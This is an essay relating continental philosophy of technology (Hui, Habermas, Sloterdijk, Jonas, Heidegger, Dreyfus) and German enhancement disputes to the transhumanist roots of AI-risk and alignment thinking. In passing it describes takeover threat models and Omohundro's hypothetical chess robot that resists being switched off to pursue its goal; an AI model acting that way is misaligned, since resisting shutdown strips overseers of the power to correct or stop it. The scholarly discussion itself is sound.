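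In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Neither company's figure measures how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the quantity that would distinguish the rows of the table.

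Hui and the alignment writers also have opposite worries about recursion. Engineers fear that a machine will preserve a bad goal through every improvement, as Omohundro's would, or that a good goal will drift as machines redesign one another. Hui thinks a recursive process should be open to change by what it meets, and he fears a closed system that uses every surprise to stay on course. If a safety team permanently locked in a good goal, it would solve the engineers' problem, but Hui would probably think it had made his worse.

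### Whether a Chinese AI would be different

The contrast between a harmonious East and a conquering West can be criticised as cultural essentialism, the belief that each culture has a fixed nature. Chinese officials also dammed and diverted rivers on an enormous scale, and European gardeners and monks had their own ideas of harmony with nature. Hui partly concedes the point in *A Conversation on Art and Cosmotechnics, Part 2* (2022), where he grants that a neat division between Western philosophers of being and Eastern philosophers of nothingness is contestable. He also warns that nostalgia for tradition can turn into nationalism, and says that China is only one example. In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, he criticises thinkers who look for national or regional "alternative modernities".

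These replies show that Hui doesn't want to return to an unspoiled past, but they leave open who decides what a tradition implies for engineers today. Confucians and Daoists disagreed about how to live, and a programmer in Shenzhen may not care about either tradition. Because Hui gives *dao* and *qi* a large role in Chinese technology, he needs some way to choose between rival readings of them.

Hui is also vague about what a different AI would be. He and Wood discuss whether technology could make room for the unknown, and he says he couldn't answer if someone asked him which parameter or function to add to an algorithm. He adds that any recipe would "close thinking". That is reasonable for a philosophy of art, but it gives an engineer no way to tell whether she has succeeded. His idea of prosthesis is more useful. A school could take pupils who had used an AI tutor for a year and pupils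 who had not, and test both groups without it. If the pupils who had used the tutor could do less on their own, it had replaced their abilities.

The history of malaria treatment suggests a modest form of technodiversity. In the early 1970s, the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou read a fourth-century medical handbook that recommended soaking sweet wormwood in water and wringing out the juice. She realised that boiling might destroy the active substance, so she extracted it at a low temperature and tested it on animals and then on patients. She took the idea from an older tradition and checked it with methods that chemists everywhere used.

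The similarity between Chinese and American laboratories is the hardest evidence for Hui to reconcile with his theory. His interviewer in *Singularity vs. Daoist Robots*, Nathan Gardels, remarked that the main Chinese cosmotechnics so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui answered that China's social credit system and 5G networks belong to the same single technological culture as the West's. In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025), he wrote more bluntly that East and West are developing "the same plan, the same technology", and mentioned the shock that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just caused in the West. DeepSeek's engineers used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. When they departed from American practice, they did so largely to get more out of chips that export controls had weakened.

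This likeness counts against the claim that cosmologies still constrain how people build technology, though it doesn't refute Hui's call for diversity, because he takes it as a symptom of the problem he describes. Competitive pressure explains the likeness better, and Hui himself describes that pressure when he says that China or Russia would lose their advantage if they slowed down. His only answer to it is "true philosophical thinking". On Dafoe's account, diversity could last without a change in philosophy wherever rivals can't exploit it, which may be partly why traditional Chinese medicine has survived alongside modern hospitals.

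Hui wrote in 2023 that the obstacles were more conceptual than technical. ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity*, the programme of a symposium at which he spoke, gives reasons to doubt this. It notes that groups trying to build more diverse AI have run short of computing power and training data, which a few companies hold in large quantities.

### *Kant Machine* and the dispute about machines

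Hui's latest book, *Kant Machine* (2026), is about AI but mentions neither cosmotechnics nor technodiversity, as the same programme points out. In it, Hui asks what would count as an intelligent machine, whether a machine can be moral, and whether an algorithm could produce perpetual peace. David Roome's *Book Review* (2026) sets out Hui's answers. Hui places Kant between programmers who write rules for a machine and those who let it learn from data. He then proposes a "Kant test" to follow Turing's, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. To pass the Kant test, a machine would have to act on moral laws it had given itself, and Hui thinks no current system can. He also argues that no algorithm can settle the conflicts on which political life depends.

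Erasmus University Rotterdam reports that Hui therefore considers alignment the wrong question. His objections are that norms differ between cultures and within countries, and that a machine always follows rules someone else has imposed. The first is a difficulty for anyone who wants to give an AI "human values". It matters less to an engineer who wants a system to stop when its operator tells it to, because people with very different values can all want that. The second is no objection to alignment work meant to prevent an AI takeover, because that work doesn't aim to give a machine moral freedom.

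Roome admires the book but thinks it places all moral reasoning inside one mind. He says that people learn to judge in the company of others, and that the immediate danger is an overworked person who hands difficult moral decisions to a fluent machine.

In *The Thinking Machine*, a sharper response published on 31 July 2026, Lee (2026) disputes Hui's concept of the machine. Hui calls recursivity the "soul" of generative AI, and Lee objects that the word covers operations with little in common. A thermostat uses feedback to hold a temperature. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and a language model writing a sentence picks each word based on the words before it. All three return to an earlier state, but for different reasons and by different means. Lee goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that a network with circular connections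 can behave as if it remembers. He says they reproduced the pattern of memory without explaining how remembering comes about.

Lee also argues that Hui moves too quickly from recursion to reflection and autonomy. Kant gave the example of a turnspit, which turns by itself once wound up but is no freer for that. Similarly, a machine can check its work against a standard a thousand times without having chosen the standard. Lee and Hui are closer on this point than Lee's tone suggests, since Hui also says that machines follow other people's rules. They disagree mainly over whether one concept can explain the whole history from feedback devices to ChatGPT. Lee has the better case, because the differences he lists affect what people can predict.

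Self-improvement is an example. Lee notes that a model in use doesn't normally alter its own parameters, which change only with further training. When Claude helps write code for its successor, the loop therefore runs through a company, which chooses the data, pays for the computers and decides whether to go ahead. People could interrupt the loop at any of those points, though competitive pressure gives them reasons not to. Lee concludes that the central issue is the power of people and institutions to set a machine's objectives. An alignment researcher can agree that machines never give themselves laws and still worry about them, since Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off in order to pursue a goal that somebody else gave it.

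## The German disputes over human enhancement and the transhumanist roots of AI risk

Hui criticised Kurzweil and Thiel as transhumanists, people who want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds beyond their present limits. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also came from the transhumanist movement. In the 1990s, they discussed on internet mailing lists how people could redesign themselves, while philosophers in Germany debated the ethics of doing so in lectures and newspapers. If German readers are unreceptive to warnings about AI, that debate may be part of the reason.

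### Existential risk among the transhumanists

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the modern movement as taking shape around Max More, who had moved from Britain to California and changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving. He and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and their principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". The institute's mailing list probably mattered more than its conferences, because people used it to argue about subjects that few academics took up. In September 1998, for example, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks debating the singularity with the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea.

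Bostrom sent his *Announcement* (1998) of the World Transhumanist Association to the same list that February. He founded the association with the British philosopher David Pearce to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline" and to make people aware of the new technologies' risks as well as their benefits. Its founding declaration says it would be tragic to lose those benefits through "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technology. The association's *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published Bostrom's paper on existential risk in March 2002.

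The movement's hopes shaped the concept. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes:

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity |
| Shriek | A posthuman society arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value |

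Someone who does not want to become posthuman could still fear a "bang," Bostrom's term for sudden extinction, but his definitions of the other classes of existential risk assume that posthumanity is worth reaching. He also considers the view that a good posthuman future must include most people alive now. On that view, the 150,000 deaths each day are already part of a potentially existential disaster.

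Bostrom counts the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers breed people for fixed social roles, as a crunch, because such a state could permanently stop humanity's development. Jonas feared such a society because of the breeding. Bostrom also discusses "dysgenic" pressures, in which less gifted people have more children until humanity becomes more fertile and less intelligent. He doubted that this would matter, since IQ scores had been rising and genetic engineering would arrive long before evolution had much effect. But early twentieth-century eugenicists had worried about the same pressures, and a German reader could hardly miss the resemblance.

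The fear of extinction doesn't depend on transhumanism. Bostrom drew on *The End of the World* (1996), in which the Canadian philosopher John Leslie surveyed threats to human survival, and Leslie's case doesn't rely on the hope of becoming posthuman.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. *Sites* (1996), a message he sent to the extropian list at seventeen, announced a web page that gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out the technologies and resources this would take and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

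Early on, Yudkowsky reasoned that if real moral values existed, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and if they didn't, a world in which AI had killed everyone would be no worse than the present one. He therefore saw no reason to hold back from building one. The first half of this argument is close to what Horkheimer called objective reason, since it relies on the idea that a sufficiently good mind will find the right ends. Under the orthogonality thesis, no one can count on that, so Yudkowsky had to give up his earlier view before he could warn people about superintelligence.

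Yudkowsky changed his mind over several years. By 2001 he was writing about "Friendly AI", and Bostrom cited that work in his 2002 paper. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls looking back at his 1997 AI designs in late 2002 and realising what they could have done. He still wanted a superintelligence if someone could make it safe. In his history, Bostrom listed Yudkowsky and himself among the transhumanists for whom reducing existential risk was a central concern.

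### Peter Singer's cancelled lectures

The German disputes began with the Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that killing a person is especially wrong because persons are aware of themselves and have wishes about their future. Newborns don't yet have such wishes, so he thought that parents and doctors should be able to end the life of a severely disabled one. He also wrote that, on one version of utilitarianism, killing a baby with haemophilia could be right if its death would lead the parents to have a healthy child instead, because total happiness would be greater.

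In June 1989, the organisers of a symposium in Marburg withdrew their invitation to Singer after protests by disability groups, and then cancelled the whole event. Dortmund's university called off a lecture on whether severely disabled newborns have a right to life. Protesters whistled and shouted when Singer spoke in Saarbrücken, and others broke up a course in Duisburg that used his book. At a 1991 lecture on animals in Zurich, a protester pulled off Singer's glasses and broke them.

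The protesters were thinking of the Nazi state, which had murdered at least 200,000 disabled and mentally ill people and called it euthanasia. Singer's Jewish parents had fled Vienna, and three of his grandparents died in the Holocaust. He answered that a state killing people it considers worthless is very different from parents deciding what is best for their child. His distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer disabled adults who had heard him ask whether their parents should have been free to kill them.

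Bostrom's movement was on good terms with Singer. In the 2002 paper that introduced existential risk, Bostrom thanked him for discussions, so a German who had followed the Singer affair would have found a familiar name there. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* also quotes Singer's "preventive principle", which holds that if it would be child abuse to inflict a condition on a newborn, then, other things being equal, it is at least permissible for parents to take steps to prevent their child from having it. But a person can accept Bostrom's warning about superintelligence and reject everything Singer wrote about infants.

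### Sloterdijk's "Rules for the Human Zoo"

Peter Sloterdijk, who taught philosophy in Karlsruhe, started a louder quarrel in July 1999 with "Rules for the Human Zoo", a lecture at Elmau castle in Bavaria that replied to Heidegger's "Letter on Humanism". He described humanism as a correspondence in which writers sent books to friends they would never meet, and schools used the books to tame young readers. He thought mass media had ended books' power to do this.

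Sloterdijk then drew from Nietzsche and Plato the idea that people have always bred other people as well as educated them, mostly without admitting it. Genetics might soon let them do it openly, by choosing a child's characteristics before birth. He thought they would need a code for such "anthropotechnics" but didn't say what it should contain.

In September, Thomas Assheuer attacked the lecture in the weekly *Die Zeit* as a "Zarathustra project", after Nietzsche's prophet, and *Der Spiegel* joined in. Critics objected to words such as *Züchtung* ("breeding") and *Selektion*, which Germans also use for the sorting of prisoners at Auschwitz. Sloterdijk answered with open letters that declared critical theory dead and accused Habermas of secretly organising the campaign, which Habermas denied. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, whose Jewish family had fled the Nazis, made a more useful objection,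 that there are no genes for morality, so nobody could breed people to be good.

Sloterdijk had asked who would write the rules, and three years later Bostrom raised much the same question about power, this time in relation to machines. Bostrom wrote that a small group controlling the first superintelligence could choose its goals, and that the posthuman world might then reflect only that group's peculiar values. He classed this outcome as a "shriek," one of his categories of existential risk. The German newspapers, however, had mainly argued about whether Sloterdijk had the right to ask the question in those words.

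### Habermas on the designed person

Habermas set out his own position in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), while German politicians were debating whether to let doctors test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them. He argued against "liberal eugenics", in which parents rather than the state choose children's genes, so his argument is harder to answer than a warning about dictators.

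Suppose a couple choose genes that will make their daughter more musical because they want a pianist. Habermas thinks that to act freely, she has to see herself as the author of her own life. To do that, she must be able to regard her body as her own and its beginning as something no other person controlled. When she learns what her parents did, she finds their intention in the body she was born with. She may wonder whose ambition she is following if she becomes a pianist, and even if she refuses, she must live with a talent they gave her for that purpose.

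Habermas distinguishes genetic enhancement from the ordinary ways parents press their ambitions on children, such as piano lessons from the age of four. He argues that upbringing takes place largely through talk, so a teenager can demand her parents' reasons, reject them, and later free herself from their influence. She can't respond in this way to genetic changes they chose before she existed.

The other half of Habermas's argument concerns equality. All children depend on their parents, but they normally grow up to become their parents' equals. A designed child could never change places with the people who designed her. Habermas thinks free and equal people must in principle be able to exchange roles, and his account of how people settle disagreements, which he calls communicative reason, requires them to regard one another this way. He feared that if designing children became normal, people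 could lose the shared understanding of themselves on which morality rests.

He makes an exception for serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that their child would have agreed to avoid it. They can't assume the same about improvements, since even an excellent memory could burden someone who would rather forget. The harm he describes is to how the daughter can understand herself and her relation to her makers. He doesn't claim that she would lack free will or legal rights.

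### Replies to Habermas

The obvious reply to Habermas is that nobody chooses her own genes. In a 2003 paper on genetic enhancement, Bostrom argued that a person with selected genes would have as much choice over her life as one who got hers by chance, and more if the selection had widened her abilities. Habermas would answer that genes received by chance don't reflect anyone's plans for the child. But the harm then depends largely on how designed people would feel about their parents' plans, which nobody can know in advance. Some might resent those plans, and others might care about them as little as most people care about why their parents chose their names.

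Bostrom's "In Defence of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) distinguished dignity as the moral status that entitles a person to respect from dignity as a kind of excellence that people can have to different degrees. He saw no reason why posthumans should lack either, because he held that dignity depends on what people are and can become, not on their origins. He argued that societies had already extended full moral status to people they once excluded, and could extend it to posthumans too.

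This answers critics who think enhancement would degrade people, but it only partly answers Habermas. He could grant the pianist full moral status and still say that her parents had wronged her by taking a power over her that she could never have over them. His objection is stronger against a gene for musical talent, which favours one way of life, than against a better immune system, which helps with almost any. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* reports a related distinction between enhancements such as height, which help a person only if others lack them, and those that are good in themselves or also benefit other people. Habermas and Bostrom could probably both accept strengthening the immune system, though Habermas would call it disease prevention.

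In the dignity paper, Bostrom also engaged directly with the continental tradition when he quoted Jonas and replied to him. Jonas had written that genetic planners would put the living in bondage to the dead, since later generations would be defenceless against choices already made for them. Bostrom replied that our descendants would have better technology than ours and could undo the changes if they preferred to be less healthy and less intelligent. His reply is plausible for a society but much less so for the pianist, who must live with her genes long before anyone can offer her a way to change them.

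Bostrom's history lists continental critiques of technology among the sources of "bioconservatism", his name for opposition to enhancement, and describes the American bioethicist Leon Kass as indebted to Jonas. Bostrom observes that bioconservatives worry more that the technology might succeed than that it might fail, which is a fair description of Habermas. By 2005, then, at least one founder of the alignment tradition had read a continental critic on technology and rejected him for a reason, so a lack of contact can't fully explain why the two traditions developed apart.

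### Whether Nietzsche was a forerunner

Bostrom saw only a surface resemblance between Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, or overman, and the posthuman. He wrote that Nietzsche wanted personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, whereas transhumanists cared about everyone's welfare and had at least as much in common with the English liberal John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche.

The German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner disagreed in 2009, in the journal that had published "Existential Risks". He argued that the similarities were fundamental, because Nietzsche and the transhumanists both regard human nature and values as changeable and want people to go beyond their present form. In his 2001 book, Habermas had mocked self-styled Nietzscheans who fantasized about breeding. Sorgner accepted the connection to Nietzsche but didn't think it discredited anyone. In a later reply to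 his critics, he compared genetic enhancement with education, which parents also impose on children and which can't always be reversed.

Max More answered in 2010 that Nietzsche had influenced his own early transhumanist writing, which settles the historical question for extropianism at least. Michael Hauskeller, another German philosopher, replied that the resemblance was shallow. He argued that transhumanists want to abolish suffering and make life longer and more comfortable, aims that Nietzsche despised. Hauskeller and Sorgner can both be partly right, since More could take the idea of overcoming humanity from Nietzsche without his contempt for comfort. The answer makes little difference to Bostrom's later work on AI, because a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is just as dangerous whether or not Nietzsche influenced transhumanism.

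### The quarrel over "TESCREAL"

The question of AI risk's transhumanist roots came up again in 2024, when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle". TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, ideas and donors, and inherited the goals of twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the same ideology drives both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the warnings about it. They recommend that engineers instead build systems for specific tasks, which others can test.

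The biographical part of the charge is well supported. The same people often moved from the extropian mailing list to existential risk and then to AI, and in January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the list in 1996. It is harder to show that eugenic aims still guide the work. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, note that even the critics are unsure how many AI researchers hold these views. They also report the main reply to the charge, that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They add that a field with objectionable origins can develop in valuable directions.

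Statistics is one such field. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation, and his followers built much of modern statistics partly to support their theories of heredity. Doctors still use correlation because anyone can check whether it works. The argument for AI takeover can be checked too. Critics can dispute whether capable systems would seek power, and evaluators can test them.

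The origins of a claim matter more when nobody can check it. When Bostrom says what humanity's potential is, or a forecaster guesses the probability of extinction, readers have to rely partly on that person's judgement, so it's reasonable to ask what that person hopes for. Bristow and colleagues borrow John Rawls's distinction between a general concept and a particular conception of it. Almost everyone can accept the concept of AI safety while rejecting a conception in which superintelligence is humanity's proper goal. The concept covers what Bostrom calls bangs, which are sudden disasters that cause extinction, but his crunches, in which humanity survives without ever becoming posthuman, count as catastrophes only under that conception.

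### Whether this history explains German coolness

Germans have been less cool toward work on AI risk than the question suggests. In the effective altruism movement's own surveys, Germany has usually had the most respondents after the United States and Britain, and Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, is German. German newspaper readers also met the warnings early. In June 2000, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed a translation of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which the American computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up some research on AI, genetics and nanotechnology. Later that month, it filled pages of its arts section with letters from the human genome sequence. Readers could easily have treated intelligent machines and designed children as one subject, but the editors clearly thought Joy's warning worth printing.

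If the enhancement disputes did make Germans sceptical, German critics of AI risk should object to its transhumanist origins. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, offer a test. They wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a group based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, and they give several reasons for rejecting longtermist priorities:

- Longtermists treat the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable, when it should be one outcome that people can promote or avoid.
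- They use experts' guesses about unprecedented events as if these were measured frequencies, like those of coin flips.
- Their sums about future generations seem neutral but leave no room for rights and dignity, which nobody can multiply.

Loi and colleagues also think longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, in which governments violate rights, democracy decays and people can no longer cooperate against larger threats. This is a good point, and close to the argument about gradual disempowerment. Their charge that longtermists treat AI development as inevitable is weaker, because one of their examples is an article in which Yudkowsky calls for shutting it down. That call would be pointless if he thought nobody could stop AI development.

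They don't mention transhumanism, eugenics, Singer or Habermas in any of their objections. They cite the American libertarian Robert Nozick for the idea that rights limit what anyone may do for a greater benefit. They also accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, which is close to what Jonas wanted. One position paper can't represent the views of a whole country, and people can inherit an attitude without knowing where it came from. But the critics who did make transhumanism and eugenics their main charge, Gebru and Torres, are based in America and published in English. Knowing the German disputes therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for making the objection.

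A better explanation may be an older German commitment to human dignity that underlies both the enhancement disputes and AlgorithmWatch's paper. The German constitution of 1949, written in response to Nazi rule, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. On that basis, the Constitutional Court in 2006 overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere means of saving others, however many it might save. Someone who agrees with the court has a reason to distrust longtermism's calculations, whatever they think about posthumans.

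The enhancement disputes may still have influenced which questions Germans ask about AI. In its 2023 opinion *Humans and Machines*, the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, asked whether each use of AI would expand or reduce human authorship, meaning people's ability to act for their own reasons and take responsibility for what they do. Habermas had asked nearly the same question about genetic enhancement.

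## Earlier contacts between continental critique and AI, 1948 to 2000

When Bostrom answered Jonas in 2005, philosophers and computer scientists had been arguing about thinking machines for more than half a century. Jonas and Heidegger wrote about cybernetics, and a few AI researchers read Heidegger or Horkheimer. Much of the argument was about whether machines could think at all, which affected what alignment writers later found useful in it.

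### Wiener's warnings

In 1949, The New York Times asked Wiener to describe the coming age of machines but never printed what he wrote. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) reports that an editor wanted a second draft and then asked for the first one again, but by then Wiener was travelling in Mexico and gave up. An independent scholar found the second draft in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in December 2012.

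In the essay, Wiener expected factories with almost no employees, in which computers would read the gauges, work the valves and check the results. He thought routine workers would not be worth hiring at any price. If employers went on valuing people as they already did, he foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He also warned that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else, and that a machine able to learn could come to act against their wishes.

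Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, replied to people who thought that nothing could come out of a machine unless someone had put it in. His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A program of this kind rates each possible move with a weighted sum:

rating = *w*₁ × (pieces gained) + *w*₂ × (change in mobility) + …

The programmer chooses the factors and their initial weights. A learning program then reviews past games, calculates which weights best fit the wins, and uses those in later games. Suppose a capture gains one piece but loses two points of mobility. With weights of 5 for pieces and 1 for mobility, the capture scores 5 − 2 = 3, and the program takes the piece. If the program often lost past games after getting hemmed in, it might raise the mobility weight to 3. The same capture then scores 5 − 6 = −1, and the program rejects a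 move its programmer would have made. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them.

Wiener also worried about speed. People might eventually understand any machine, but only long after it had finished its task. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could be bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He compared people who wanted intelligent machines to Roman slaveholders, who wanted their slaves to be both clever and completely obedient but could not have both.

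Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science* in 1960. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists the two together. Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer. His argument doesn't answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, where the machine harms the owner by carrying out its instructions exactly and needs no will to do so.

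Alignment writers now claim Wiener as a predecessor. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) traces concern about alignment to him, and *TASRA* (2023) places him in a line that runs from the novelist Samuel Butler through Alan Turing to I. J. Good, who added the threat of rapid self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects dozens of definitions of the control problem, including one that names Turing, Wiener and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. No continental critic appears in any of these accounts. The accounts are also better evidence that Wiener's ideas resembled later alignment work than that they influenced it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made most of their case before anyone found Wiener's 1949 essay, although he had retold some of its fables elsewhere.

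Wiener was at least as worried about who would receive the new machines as about the purpose put into them. Alignment writers usually quote his sentence about purpose and leave out what he wrote about factory workers. In a passage of *Cybernetics* (1948) reposted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he says that scientists could only hand their work over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". They couldn't suppress it, because if they refused, less responsible engineers would do the work. Wiener made this argument from competitive pressure six years before Ellul published *La Technique*.

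### Jonas and Heidegger on cybernetics

Jonas objected to how cyberneticists used the word "purpose". In 1943, Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) describes as the founding paper of cybernetics. They called behaviour purposeful if it was directed towards a goal, and their examples included a torpedo that steers itself towards its target.

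In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), Jonas answered that the torpedo carries out the purpose of the crew that fired it and has none of its own. When a fox chases a rabbit, feedback between its eyes and muscles guides the chase, but the fox gives chase only because it is hungry. An organism has to keep going in order to exist, whereas a machine still exists when someone switches it off. Jonas also complained that cyberneticists left themselves out of their theory, explaining other people's purposes as feedback while assuming that they themselves were really trying to find the truth.

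Jonas may well have been right that a torpedo has no purpose of its own, but it is still dangerous to a ship. The takeover argument likewise doesn't depend on whether a machine's purposes are its own. Jonas later built his ethics on the idea he had used against cybernetics, that living things are concerned with their own existence. That idea probably also made him less likely to think of machines as a cause of human extinction. His 1979 book is mainly about damage to nature and the technical remaking of human beings.

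Heidegger expected much more of cybernetics. In a 1964 lecture, he called it the "new fundamental science" that would soon guide all the others (English version in *GA14*). He explained why in a 1965 talk in Switzerland, translated as *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking* (Heidegger, 2010). He argued that philosophy had broken up into separate sciences such as psychology and sociology, and that cybernetics was reuniting them by describing whatever they studied as a process that people could steer with information and feedback. In his view, scientists judged concepts by their results, so truth came to mean efficiency and philosophy became superfluous.

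Heidegger also reported that cybernetics treats the human being as "a disturbing factor" in its calculations. He expected its practitioners to deal with the disturbance by treating freedom as something they could plan, and he connected all this with enframing. He was describing how scientists think about people, so his complaint would stand even if no machine ever harmed anyone. The phrase "a disturbing factor" may still remind a modern reader of a superintelligence that removes people because they interfere with its goal.

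Heidegger's prediction that cybernetics would replace philosophy was wrong as a forecast about one science. Cybernetics soon lost ground to computer science and AI, and universities still teach philosophy. Heidegger could answer that the name matters little, since engineers in many fields now work with information and feedback. Either way, he expected cybernetics to succeed and called its dominance "assured".

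### Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher at MIT who admired Heidegger, wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He argued that AI was making no real progress, and expanded the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He said that several branches of AI had succeeded early and then stagnated, and compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

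Most AI researchers at the time gave a computer facts about the world and rules for using them. Dreyfus thought this could never reproduce ordinary understanding, which depends on knowing which facts and rules are relevant. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the table. A rule to remove everything would include the flowers, so the programmer adds an exception for flowers. But wilted flowers should go, unless a guest brought them and is still in the room. Each exception needs further exceptions, and a rule for choosing between rules needs another rule for when to apply it. Someone who lives in the house avoids this endless series of rules without noticing, because she knows what a dinner is for and cares how it goes.

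Dreyfus took this picture of understanding from Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). A carpenter encounters a hammer as something for driving nails, in a workshop full of other tools and half-finished jobs. She doesn't first perceive an object of a certain weight and then assign it a use. Most of what she knows is how to work in that setting, and Dreyfus denied that anyone could write this down as a list of facts.

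Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument about skill with his brother Stuart, an engineer, in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her. With practice, she starts to notice the sound of the engine, and an expert changes gear when it feels right. The brothers argued that building an expert system (a program of rules collected by interviewing specialists) means asking experts to go back to the rules they followed as beginners.

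Terry Winograd came to a similar view after succeeding at the kind of programming Dreyfus criticised. Around 1970, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed English instructions about coloured blocks in a simulated world. He and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister who had studied in California, drew on Heidegger in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). In one of their examples, a person who wants a drink asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told, truthfully but unhelpfully, that there is some in the cells of the eggplant.

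Winograd and Flores concluded that designers should build tools for people, who can already understand, instead of trying to build machines that understand. Heidegger had pointed out that people notice a tool mainly when it breaks, so Winograd and Flores wanted designers to anticipate breakdowns. Flores's company sold the Coordinator, an email program in which users labelled their messages as requests, promises and so on. Although critics of explicit rules had inspired the program, it made users classify everything they said to a colleague, and some disliked this.

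### What later systems bore out and what they overtook

Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. Most of the market for expert systems collapsed around the end of the 1980s, and the Cyc project, begun in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand without producing a machine with common sense. The systems that succeeded learned from examples, and no engineer could write down the rules a language model uses to pick its next word.

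He was mostly wrong about what this implied. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second, using speed to make up for its lack of human intuition. Language was a harder test. Winograd had used a sentence about councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead. In 2012, researchers built a test from such pairs, believing it would require common sense. By 2020, language models answered about 90% of the original questions correctly.

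The Dreyfus brothers were more sympathetic to neural networks than to rule-based systems, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and something like a human body. Language models have no bodies, yet they generalise well enough to hold a conversation. A follower of Dreyfus could say that the models get human concerns from text written by people with bodies. This may be true, and it could explain some of the models' odd mistakes, but it no longer supports a prediction that the models will fail.

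People who worried about superintelligence therefore had little reason to study Heidegger. They were likely to encounter his ideas from *Being and Time*, which Dreyfus used to argue that AI wouldn't work. If Dreyfus was right, nobody needed an alignment theory, and he offered no guidance for the case where AI succeeded. Heidegger's concept of enframing, which assumes technology succeeds, played little part in the dispute. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied risks from AI, did return to Dreyfus and judged that he had been largely right about the AI of his time. But they were assessing famous predictions, so they evaluated his philosophy as a forecast.

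They could have found more in it. The answer about the eggplant is the kind of mistake Wiener feared from a literal-minded genie. Winograd and Flores saw a program that wasn't intelligent enough to understand a request, while Wiener imagined a machine powerful enough to carry one out. A machine that is good at reaching goals but bad at recognizing what matters to people would fit both descriptions.

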